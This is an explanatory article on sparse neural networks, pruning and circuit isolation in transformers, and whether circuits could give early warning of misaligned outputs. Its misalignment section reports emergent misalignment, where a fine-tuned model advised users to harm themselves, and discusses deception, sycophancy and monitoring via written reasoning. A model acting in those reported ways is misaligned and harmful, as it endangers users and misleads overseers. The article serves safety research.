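# Pruning sparse neural networks to isolate circuits, and whether this helps detect misaligned outputs early

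## What circuits, sparsity and pruning are, and why they might expose misalignment

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from data. Training produces a set of numbers, often billions of them, and nobody can simply read off from them why the network produced a given output. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work back from these numbers to the algorithm they carry out. One approach starts with a sparse network, in which most connections are zero. Researchers then prune it, removing parts until what remains is just enough for one behaviour. They call what remains a circuit. Part of the interest in circuits comes from AI safety, because if a model's harmful or deceptive outputs also come from circuits, people who knew those circuits might be able to catch such outputs early.

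### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and predicts the next one. For each token it holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each place in the list is a channel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer of the network reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back to it.

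A weight is one learned number, which sets the strength of one connection. A neuron multiplies each channel it reads by a weight, sums the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function *f*:

activation = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the channel values, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a learned constant. A common choice for *f* is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are in MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers and work on one token at a time. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query at the current token, and a key and a value at that token and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of that key's token's value the head copies to the current position.

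A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on Python code and traced the circuit one of them uses to choose the closing mark. In the earliest MLP layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Where the string should end, the head finds the opening mark and copies its type forward, and the model predicts the matching mark.

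### Why single neurons are hard to read

In a dense model, an ordinary network with nearly all weights nonzero, neurons are seldom this tidy. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They looked for a subtle shared feature that would explain this and found none. Language models have the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for the names of cities and people in some contexts, and for dates or program code in others. Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that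 nobody can examine separately.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has units, so each unit helps represent several. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced it in a tiny network that had to represent five features, or properties of the input, in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

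*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three colours, placed as far apart as possible in a plane: red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A mixture's position is the sum of its colours' positions, each multiplied by the amount of that colour. A dark red made of one third red alone lands on (1/3, 0). So does a salmon pink made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, because the vertical parts of green and blue cancel and their horizontal parts offset two thirds of the red. Nobody can tell the two colours apart from the point alone. If at most two of the three colours can be present at once, however, salmon pink is ruled out and every point corresponds to exactly one mixture.

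Even then, the stored colours interfere with each other. If a later layer measures each colour by taking the dot product with its direction, pure red gives 1 for red and −1/2 for both green and blue. A ReLU removes the negative values, but full red together with full green gives only 1/2 for each. This interference is tolerable while few features are active together. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many can be active at once in a simplified model where each feature is either on or off. With *d* dimensions and feature directions spread as evenly as possible, the network can recover any set of active features whose size is up to the order of √*d*. If the active features are chosen at random, their expected number can rise to the order of *d*/log *n*, where *n* is the total number of features.

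Rare features are therefore likely candidates for superposition, as *From Approximation to Emergence* also concludes. This complicates safety work, because the concepts behind a rare kind of misbehaviour may well be among the features in superposition.

Elhage and colleagues hypothesise that dense networks use superposition to noisily simulate much larger, highly sparse networks, in which each feature would have its own neuron. If so, one could try to avoid superposition by training something closer to the large sparse network from the start.

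### Circuits, nodes and pruning

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. Gao and colleagues divide the network more finely, so that each node is an individual neuron, an attention channel (one number within a head's query, key or value), or a single read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. The simplest circuit through an MLP layer has three nodes (a read from one residual channel, a neuron, and a write to one residual channel) and two edges. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

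Working at such a fine grain makes sense because neurons, attention heads and layers all seem to be poor units for dividing up a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence, including that attention heads are polysemantic, as neurons are, and that some representations seem to span several layers. The paper divides reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Pruning belongs to the first step, since it yields a candidate set of parts that someone still has to interpret and test.

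To prune a network one needs a mask, a list with a keep-or-remove decision for every node. One also needs a rule for what removal means, because the remaining computation still expects a number where the node used to be. Switching a part off in this way is ablation. Zero ablation puts in a zero. Mean ablation puts in the node's average activation over a large body of text. With *m* = 1 for "keep" and *m* = 0 for "remove", mean ablation replaces the activation *x* by

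*m* · *x* + (1 − *m*) · (average of *x*)

Replacing a neuron's activation with its average, called mean ablation, often disrupts the network less than setting it to zero. If a neuron sits near 5 on almost every input, later layers have adapted to that level, and zeroing it can do damage unrelated to the information the neuron carries. Mean ablation removes the variation but keeps the background level. The next step is to find a mask that keeps few nodes while keeping the task loss low. Task loss is the prediction error on the examples that define the behaviour. Gao and colleagues learn the mask by gradient descent, the same kind of optimisation that trains the network.

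The circuit that the search returns is a hypothesis about the full model. Its faithfulness is how closely it reflects the full model's computation. Gao and colleagues test this by ablating everything outside the circuit to see whether the behaviour persists, and by ablating only the circuit to see whether the behaviour fails. They concede that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

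Pruning was in use long before anyone applied it to isolating circuits, usually to save computation. LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, removed unimportant weights to make networks faster and better at generalising. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that could reach the same accuracy as the full network if trained alone. Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, already wanted to trim networks partly to understand them in terms of minimal "rules".

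Pruning for compression aims to keep all of a network's abilities while using fewer weights, and the result need not be legible. When the goal is explanation, researchers choose one behaviour to keep and don't try to preserve the others, so a network pruned down to closing quotation marks is useless as a language model.

### Kinds of sparsity

The word "sparse" describes several properties of networks. In a weight-sparse model, training has forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, and the same weights are zero for every input. Activation sparsity means that few units are active on any one input, however many weights connect them. The same models are also mildly activation-sparse, with about one activation in four nonzero wherever training enforces this sparsity. Mixture-of-experts models, a common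 design among large language models, contain many subnetworks and send each token through only a few of them. Most of the network is idle for any one token, but almost all its weights are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues count such models as dense.

Much interpretability work has pursued activation sparsity, mainly by training a second network to represent a model's activations using a few active units out of very many. Sharkey and colleagues object that this describes the activations but not the mechanism that computes them, which lies largely in the weights. Weight sparsity acts directly on that mechanism, so that a neuron with only a few incoming connections has only a few possible causes to examine.

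A model can become sparser while growing larger. A layer of 1,000 neurons that each read 1,000 channels has a million weights. Shrinking the layer saves weights but leaves fewer neurons to represent the same concepts, which makes crowding worse. If the layer is instead widened to 10,000 neurons and 10,000 channels, but only a million of its 100 million possible weights can be nonzero, the number of working weights stays the same. There are then ten times as many neurons to represent the concepts, and each reads about 100 channels instead of 1,000. Gao and colleagues set up this comparison by increasing the model's width while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed.

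Researchers want networks that people can understand, and sparsity is only a proxy for that. Sharkey and colleagues warn that the proxy fails under enough optimisation pressure, using examples from activation sparsity. In one, a unit that seems to detect words beginning with "e" does not activate on "elephant", because a separate elephant unit has absorbed that case. The first unit's label is then wrong for a word that few people would think to check. Weight-sparse training also optimises a proxy, so the same concern applies to it.

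### Misaligned outputs and the hope of early warning

A misaligned output is, roughly, one that goes against what a model's developers intend or against the interests of the people it affects. Measuring misalignment requires more specific categories. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) scores eight behaviours separately: abusive and toxic content, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination, and sycophancy. Many people would sooner call a hallucinated fact a mistake than misalignment. Some of these behaviours are also hard for any monitor to detect from the text alone. Dangerous instructions are often recognisable, but the wording of a false answer may look just like that of a true one. For deception, hallucination, sycophancy and discrimination,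 the benchmark therefore has to compare the response with a reference answer or a known fact.

Such outputs can arise through emergent misalignment. Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a small specialised dataset, and they expect little else to change. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on only insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice to users to electrocute themselves. In a control experiment, they presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats this control as defining the phenomenon. Domingues and colleagues define emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour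 that is caused by fine-tuning, appears on prompts and in content outside the fine-tuning domain, and does not merely reflect a loss of capability. By this definition, a model trained on bad medical advice does not show emergent misalignment merely by giving more bad medical advice.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the post that accompanied the work of Gao and colleagues, lists "early warning signs of unsafe or strategically misaligned behavior" among the goals of interpretability. OpenAI acknowledges that it is already easier to monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering. But it calls full reliance on that brittle and expects that it may stop working over time, whereas an account of the computation itself would rest on fewer assumptions. Early warning is a goal for interpretability in general, and the circuits in the post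 all concern Python code. Gao and colleagues come closest to a plan when they suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, on a narrow set of examples of something like deception or refusal.

For a pruned circuit to give warning of a misaligned output, four things have to be true.

1. The behaviour has a compact circuit. Closing a quotation mark plainly does. Misalignment might instead be spread thinly over the whole network, or be several behaviours that share a name. One encouraging sign comes from Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, who fine-tuned a model of 3 billion weights on three kinds of bad advice and found the same three attention heads among the five highest-ranked each time, though restoring all five to their original behaviour reduced the misalignment without abolishing it.

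2. Pruning finds that circuit. The search needs examples and a loss that capture the behaviour. For the quotation marks there are two possible next tokens and one is right. A manipulative answer may run to several hundred tokens with no single one that makes it manipulative, so it is much less clear what the mask should preserve.

3. The circuit is faithful. A small subnetwork can reproduce a behaviour by a route that the full model does not normally take. A monitor attached to that route would be watching the wrong place.

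4. The circuit's activity distinguishes bad outputs from good ones, in time to act. This does not follow from the other conditions. The quotation-mark circuit is at work whenever the model closes a string, whether or not it picks the correct mark, so the bare fact that it is active says nothing about an error. In the same way, a circuit that produces dangerous advice might also be active when a model warns against it. Removing a behaviour is less demanding, because an engineer can ablate the circuit without ever knowing which inputs would have set it off. Detection has to get the individual case right, and early enough. A check on activations while the model is still writing could stop a response before anyone reads it, and a check after fine-tuning could hold back a release. If the circuit's activity gives the misbehaviour away only once the harmful words are on the page, a filter that reads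 the text would do just as well.

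## Training a language model with most of its weights at zero

A behaviour is more likely to have a compact circuit if the network has few connections to begin with. Gao and colleagues therefore make the network sparse during training rather than afterwards, by setting most of the weights to zero at the end of every training step. Their model is otherwise mostly an ordinary transformer, built like GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019.

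### The model and its training data

Most of the experiments use 8 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 channels and inputs of at most 256 tokens. This design is shallower and wider than the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 channels. The extra width spreads a fixed number of nonzero weights over more neurons.

The model trains on Python code generated by two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. About 10 billion tokens are especially simple and repetitive code, and another 25 billion are closer to the full range of Python. The simple portion is modeled on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories plain enough that very small models can learn to write coherently from them. Gao and colleagues hoped the simple code would make interesting circuits appear in smaller models, but did not test this.

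The sparse models use a modified GPT-2 architecture in which normalization leaves zeros unchanged. GPT-2 subtracts the average of all the channels before each layer and rescales the result, so a channel at zero usually becomes nonzero. The sparse models instead use RMSNorm, which only rescales. Their attention heads are also narrow, with 16 channels each. Narrow heads run less efficiently but seemed more likely to have a single clear function, though the evidence for this is anecdotal.

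A table with an entry for every pair of tokens is deliberately left dense. It adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It can record, for example, that a colon often follows `else`, which the sparse weights would otherwise have to store. The table lowers the model's loss, and because each entry is easy to read, it doesn't make the model much harder to understand.

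To make the activations mildly sparse too, the model keeps only the largest quarter by absolute value at each set of nodes. Gao and colleagues found that adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and interpretability.

### Keeping only the largest weights

Each training step goes like this:

1. The model predicts the next tokens in a batch of code, and the training program computes how a small change to each weight would affect the error. It does this for the weights currently at zero as well.
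2. A standard optimiser, AdamW, adjusts all the weights to reduce the error.
3. In each matrix, the program keeps a set number of weights with the largest absolute size and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a matrix has 12 weights and may keep only 3. After the optimiser's adjustment it might look like this:

```
 0.90   -0.10    0.05    0.30
-0.20   -1.20    0.10    0.40
 0.05    0.60   -0.30    0.02
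```

The program keeps −1.20, 0.90 and 0.60 and sets the other nine weights to zero. At the next step, the optimiser adjusts all 12 again. If the 0.60 shrinks to 0.15 while the last weight in the middle row moves from zero to 0.20, the program keeps the 0.20 and drops the 0.15, so one connection replaces another. (Real adjustments are much smaller.) A dropped weight restarts from exactly zero, so it can return only if a single adjustment carries it past the smallest weight still kept. This makes it hard for new connections to form, and Gao and colleagues suspect that their method explores the possible patterns of connections less efficiently than it could.

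Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights. The limit also covers the biases (the learned constants) and the matrices that convert tokens into channel values and back. The sparsest models keep about 1 in 1,000 weights. In a less sparse model that keeps 1 in 100, a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix keeps only about 42,000 of its 4.2 million weights, or roughly 20 per channel.

Training starts with a fully dense model, and the number of nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training. If the target is to keep 1 weight in 100, about half the weights are still nonzero a quarter of the way through training. Gao and colleagues found that this gradual decline helps substantially. A plausible reason is that early in training the largest weights are large mostly by chance, so pruning immediately would keep connections almost at random. For the largest and sparsest models, they extended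 the decline over 80% of training.

Sparser networks needed larger adjustments at each step, so the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments, includes a factor of 1/√*L*₀, where *L*₀ is the number of nonzero weights. When *L*₀ falls to a hundredth of its starting value, this factor rises tenfold. Without it, gradually reducing *L*₀ brought no benefit. Training was also unstable unless the program capped the size of the gradients.

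Other parts of the recipe have weaker support. A neuron that loses too many connections may go dead, meaning that it is never active again. To prevent this, the program keeps at least four nonzero weights for each neuron and attention channel. This rule raised the loss and had no clear effect on interpretability, and Gao and colleagues are not sure they would use it again. They also found a bug that made the biases and token matrices go abruptly from dense to sparse midway through training, but they left it in because fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly worse. Training on more tokens lowered the model's loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger.

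### A smooth penalty instead

The main alternative is to charge the model for each connection, by adding the number of nonzero weights to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction error + *λ* · (number of nonzero weights)

Here *λ* sets the penalty for each connection. Gradient descent relies on the effects of small changes to the weights, but a small change almost never alters the count. For example, shrinking a weight from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the count the same. The count drops only when a weight reaches exactly zero, so the gradient does not indicate which weights to shrink.

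Louizos and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2018. They multiply each weight by a random gate between 0 and 1, drawn from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1. Training then adjusts the probability that each gate is open, and the penalty becomes the expected number of open gates:

total loss = average prediction error + *λ* · (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that gate *i* is not zero. These probabilities can change gradually, so gradient descent can work on them.

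Gao and colleagues compared this method with their own on a toy language task. Under a strong penalty, the model often switched off all its weights and could learn nothing more, so they stopped the penalty from rewarding sparsity beyond a fixed point and changed how the gates were initialised. The loss was still slightly higher than with their own method at every level of sparsity. They note that Gale and colleagues found much the same in machine translation in 2019. A small difference on a toy task doesn't rule out the smooth penalty for larger models, but keeping the largest weights is also more practical because the researcher chooses the number of nonzero weights directly. With a penalty, the researcher has to try different values of *λ* to see how many weights survive.

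### Why scattered zeros are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model took one day to train, a sparse model of equal ability would take between three months and nearly three years on the same hardware.

Multiplying by zero takes a graphics processor (GPU) as long as multiplying by any other number. A matrix with 1% of its weights nonzero therefore takes as long to multiply as a full matrix of the same size, unless the program can skip the zeros. Skipping them is difficult on current GPUs because most of their arithmetic power is in units called Tensor Cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers, up to 128 by 256 at a time. Training leaves the nonzero weights scattered irregularly. Even if only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of that size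 contains about 33 nonzero weights on average, so there are hardly any empty blocks to skip.

A GPU also has general-purpose units, called CUDA cores, which can pick out individual weights. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the Tensor Cores can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the other units only about 60 trillion. Based on arithmetic alone, the CUDA cores should be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they were faster only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory is slow too. Tensor Cores can exploit a more regular pattern, with at least two zeros in every four consecutive weights, but this can at most double their speed, and the measured gains were generally smaller.

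Training is harder to speed up than running a finished model. Making a prediction and passing the error back through the layers both involve multiplying by the sparse weight matrix, so both could skip zeros. But computing the weight updates involves multiplying two dense matrices. Only a few of the results will matter, but the program has to compute them all and rank the weights to identify which. These three steps take about the same time in an ordinary network, so even if the first two took no time, training would be at most three times as fast. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, including those at zero, and discarding most of these averages made the model worse.

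Gao and colleagues think many of these problems can be solved. Sorting the weights by size takes significant time, and searching directly for the cut-off value is much faster. In some experiments, reducing the number of nonzero weights rapidly over the first few steps led to a similar final loss, which would avoid the long, compute-intensive dense phase. The program might also estimate which weights are among the largest, or spread that calculation over many steps. Better ways to revive dead neurons would waste less of the network. The team put off much of this work because it would have slowed their experiments.

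Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to run as efficiently as dense ones, even on chips designed for them. Such a chip would need wiring to carry any weight to any place, and that wiring would take up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. They therefore think it unlikely that anyone will train frontier models this way. They hope instead to build one fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and to learn from it how such models work in general. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, the paper's first author, writes that weight sparsity comes at "a terrible cost" but guarantees that nodes interact through few connections. He accepts the downside of having to train a new model in order to get clean circuits.

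### Later attempts to scale up

Gao and colleagues could not scale their original models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Faster hardware would not necessarily solve this, because allowing more nonzero weights at a given width makes a model more capable but also enlarges its circuits. They still describe scaling as a challenge in the 2026 conference version of the paper, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, does too.

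Follow-up work has mostly used small models. Drori, in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), retrained weight-sparse models on simple English stories, with residual streams of 1,024 and 3,072 channels. His code supports several GPUs and ran about three times as fast as the original in his tests, which is useful but small compared with the 100 to 1,000 times more compute that weight-sparse models need. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), studied individual weights in the existing models from both projects and did not train larger ones.

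Activation sparsity has been scaled much further. Sakana AI's *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* describes GPU code that packs the few active values into a format that fits the usual block-by-block multiplication. About 99% of tokens are sparse enough for this fast route, and the rest go through an ordinary dense calculation. Sakana AI reports speedups of more than 20% on models with billions of weights. Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations* that larger models tolerate sparse activations better. Both projects aimed to improve efficiency, and neither result shows that the models are easier to understand.

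### Making activations sparse instead

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used activation sparsity to make neurons readable. Their model, published in October 2026, has 5 layers and a residual stream of 256 channels, and it trains on TinyStories. Its MLP layers are very wide, but only a few neurons in each may be active on any one token:

MLP(*x*) = *V*ₒᵤₜ · TopK(ReLU(*V*ᵢₙ *x*))

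The matrix *V*ᵢₙ and the ReLU compute an activation for every neuron, and TopK keeps the *K* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. *V*ₒᵤₜ then writes the result to the residual stream. In the main model, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and *K* is 8, so about 1 neuron in 1,000 is active on a given token. The weights are still dense, since every neuron has a weight for each of the 256 channels it reads from and each of the 256 it writes to.

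To measure how readable the neurons were, Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the passages that most strongly activated a neuron and asked for a description. Using only this description, GPT-4o-mini then had to judge which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5 on average. Over 100 randomly chosen neurons the results were:

| Model | MLP neurons per layer | Score |
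|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 |

The dense model of the same width gained little from its extra neurons, so most of the improvement comes from sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. But explaining why a neuron is active would still require making sense of its 256 incoming weights.

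The model's circuits are similarly limited, because each explains a single prediction and includes only MLP neurons, whereas Gao and colleagues' circuits cover a whole task and include the attention channels. They are impressively small, however, for a language model trained on English. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "eat". With all but 11 MLP neurons set to zero, it assigns 95% of that probability, and with only those 11 set to zero, it assigns a fifth of it. In 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the probability, with a median of 12.

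Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models to find out how much sparsity costs. They varied *K* and the width multiplier *M*, which is the number of MLP neurons divided by the number of residual channels. A simple formula fits the loss on unseen stories well (*R*² = 0.944):

loss ≈ 1.696 · *M*^(−0.038) · *K*^(−0.015)

Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, while halving the number of active neurons raises it by about 1%. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times as wide offsets that increase. For the main model, with *M* = 32 and *K* = 8, the formula gives a loss of 1.44, and the measured loss was 1.466.

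This is encouraging, since the drawback of sparsity seems modest and predictable. But all 35 models have the same depth and the same 256 channels, so we can't tell from the formula whether this would hold in a model many times larger. Very wide layers also waste neurons. With *M* = 64 and *K* = 8, 22.9% of neurons were dead, even though the training program regularly reset those that were almost never active. The main model has eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model with the same loss. The extra neurons add computation even with TopK, because the model must calculate every activation before it can choose the largest eight.

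*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026), a larger experiment, divides each MLP layer into 768 small subnetworks, or experts, and uses 38 of them for each token. Each expert writes to its own single channel, so two experts in the same layer cannot overwrite each other. Trained on 10 billion tokens, the model reached a loss of 2.417, compared with 2.452 for a dense model that used about the same computation per token, but it had 274 million weights to the dense model's 104 million. It scored 0.523 on a measure of how specifically a description fits each channel of the MLP output, while the dense model scored 0.375. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model reached a much lower loss, 2.22, but scored only 0.268 on the same measure. The separation between experts holds only within a layer, since attention and later layers can mix the channels again.

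Korznikov and colleagues used the Sparse Transformer to test the idea that dense networks imitate larger sparse ones. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of a sparse one with 8,192. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron mixed sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", words after "together", and expressions of time. This is superposition in a model trained on real text, though the dense layer was trained to copy a sparse one instead of developing on its own.

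Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to check two methods that try to recover sparse features from dense activations. They could check the results because the output was a sum of contributions from a few known neurons. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's output from that same output, while a transcoder learns to predict the output from the layer's input. They compared the directions each method found with the true ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the sparse autoencoder 0.465. Both methods recovered the true neurons only approximately, even with the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

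## Extracting sparse structure from an ordinary trained model

The models people use are dense, and retraining one from scratch as a weight-sparse model would cost far too much. Researchers who want a sparse circuit from such a model therefore have to start from its existing weights. They can link the model to a sparse one trained beside it, train it further to use fewer connections, or rewrite its weights in another form that preserves its behaviour. These options differ in cost and in whether the resulting circuit describes the original model or a changed version of it.

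### Bridges to a sparse model

Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model to compute the same things at the same depth as an existing dense model. A channel in one model has no natural counterpart in the other, so the researchers also trained maps, called bridges, that translate between the two sets of activations. There is one bridge before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Its encoder converts dense activations into activations for the sparse model, using a matrix followed by a step that keeps only the largest values by absolute size. Its decoder, a single matrix, converts them back. A bridge is therefore a kind of sparse autoencoder whose hidden units are the sparse model's channels.

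The sparse model still learns to predict the next token, and three further losses tie it to the dense model. Let *h*ᵢᵈ and *h*ᵢˢ be the dense and sparse residual streams just before sublayer *i* (an attention or MLP layer), and let *f*ᵢ and *g*ᵢ be the encoder and decoder there. One loss penalises errors of translation in both directions:

matching loss = Σᵢ [ NMSE(*f*ᵢ(*h*ᵢᵈ), *h*ᵢˢ) + NMSE(*g*ᵢ(*h*ᵢˢ), *h*ᵢᵈ) ]

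NMSE is the mean squared error, normalised for the scale of the activations. A translation can have a small average error and still get wrong the one detail that later layers need. For the other two losses, the training program therefore runs one model up to sublayer *i*, translates, and finishes the run in the other model:

dense-to-sparse loss = Σᵢ KL(*y*ᵈ, *S*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ(*h*ᵢᵈ)))

sparse-to-dense loss = Σᵢ KL(*y*ᵈ, *D*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ(*h*ᵢˢ)))

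Here *S*ᵢ and *D*ᵢ are the sparse and dense models from sublayer *i* onwards, and *y*ᵈ is the dense model's prediction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums *p* · log(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens and is zero only when the predictions *p* and *q* agree. Ideally, every mixture of sparse and dense sublayers would predict well. A 4-layer model has 8 sublayers and so 256 mixtures, and Gao and colleagues trained only on those that switch once between sparse and dense.

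The bridges let a researcher change the value of one interpretable channel in the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense one. Gao and colleagues pruned the sparse model to a circuit for a task and hand-picked a channel that mattered to the task and seemed to have a clear meaning. At each token, they took the difference between the channel's value on the prompt and its value on a contrasting prompt. They multiplied this difference by the channel's row of the decoder to get a change to the dense model's activations, which they applied at strengths from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference).

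They tried this on two tasks in a 4-layer dense model. For the quotation mark task, they chose a channel that distinguishes single from double marks at the input to the last attention layer. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double mark, and they pushed the channel towards its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

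The other task used a separate sparse model bridged to the same dense one. The model has to predict a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. One channel at the input to the last MLP layer is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. When the researchers gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and pushed this channel towards its `while True` value, the probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than for the quotation marks. They describe this as consistent with partially editing the dense model's representation. Perhaps the dense model also stores the information in directions that this channel doesn't cover.

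Both experiments suggest that the two models represent some of the same things, and that a linear map can translate between those representations. They are weaker evidence that the models share circuits, because two models can both represent quote type but compute or use it through different connections. Bridges also don't avoid the heavy compute that weight-sparse training requires, since someone has to train the sparse model first, even if only on a narrow set of examples.

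### Retraining the model to use fewer connections

Another option is to continue training the dense model itself while penalising it for using connections. Draye, Lei and colleagues did this for attention only in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025). In their work, an edge is a link within an attention head that carries information from an earlier token to a later one.

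Ordinary attention never removes such an edge entirely. It uses the softmax function, which gives every earlier token a positive share, however small, so a little information always gets through. Draye and colleagues add a gate that is either open or shut. For query *q*ᵢ and key *k*ⱼ, the gate opens with probability

P(*A*ᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The head multiplies its usual attention share by *A*ᵢⱼ, so a shut gate blocks the edge completely. Everything else stays as it was, which means that the pretrained weights can go straight into the new design.

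The training program then looks for the fewest open gates at which the prediction error stays at or below a target *τ*:

minimise (expected number of open gates) + *λ* · (prediction error − *τ*)

The program adjusts *λ* as it goes. If the error is above the target, *λ* rises and accuracy counts for more. If the error is below the target, *λ* falls and the pressure to shut gates grows. A researcher can therefore choose an acceptable loss in advance and get whatever sparsity is compatible with it, without trying different penalties.

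Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion. For OLMo, they trained only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of additional weights that adjusts the existing ones. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges and OLMo kept 0.44%. GPT-2's loss started at 3.48 with a target of 3.50, and OLMo's started at 2.25 with a target of 2.29. Both ended within 0.01 of their targets. At this sparsity, a GPT-2 head has far fewer than one open edge per token on average, so most tokens receive nothing from most heads.

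Circuits also became smaller. When GPT-2 had to copy the next letter of a repeated sequence, 9 heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original model. Across all the tasks and both models, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads, a modest reduction, and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges, which the training penalised.

In another example, GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small", and Draye and colleagues traced how features related to "large" affect that prediction. In the sparse model, five attention heads carry 80% of the effect, and all of them read from the word "large" and write at the end of the prompt. The dense model needs more than forty heads to carry the same share. However, the method leaves the MLP layers dense. It can show that information moved from one word to another, but researchers need other tools, here transcoders,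 to find out what the information was.

Draye and colleagues make attention sparse for every task at once. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) instead retrains a model to concentrate one chosen behaviour in fewer connections. These connections run between whole attention heads and whole MLP layers, and GPT-2 has 2,041 of them. In each round, the program ranks the remaining connections by importance to the behaviour, cuts up to 30% of them, and trains a low-rank adapter so that the reduced model reproduces the original's predictions. If accuracy on the task falls by more than 0.05, or perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on other text rises by more than 5%, the program undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

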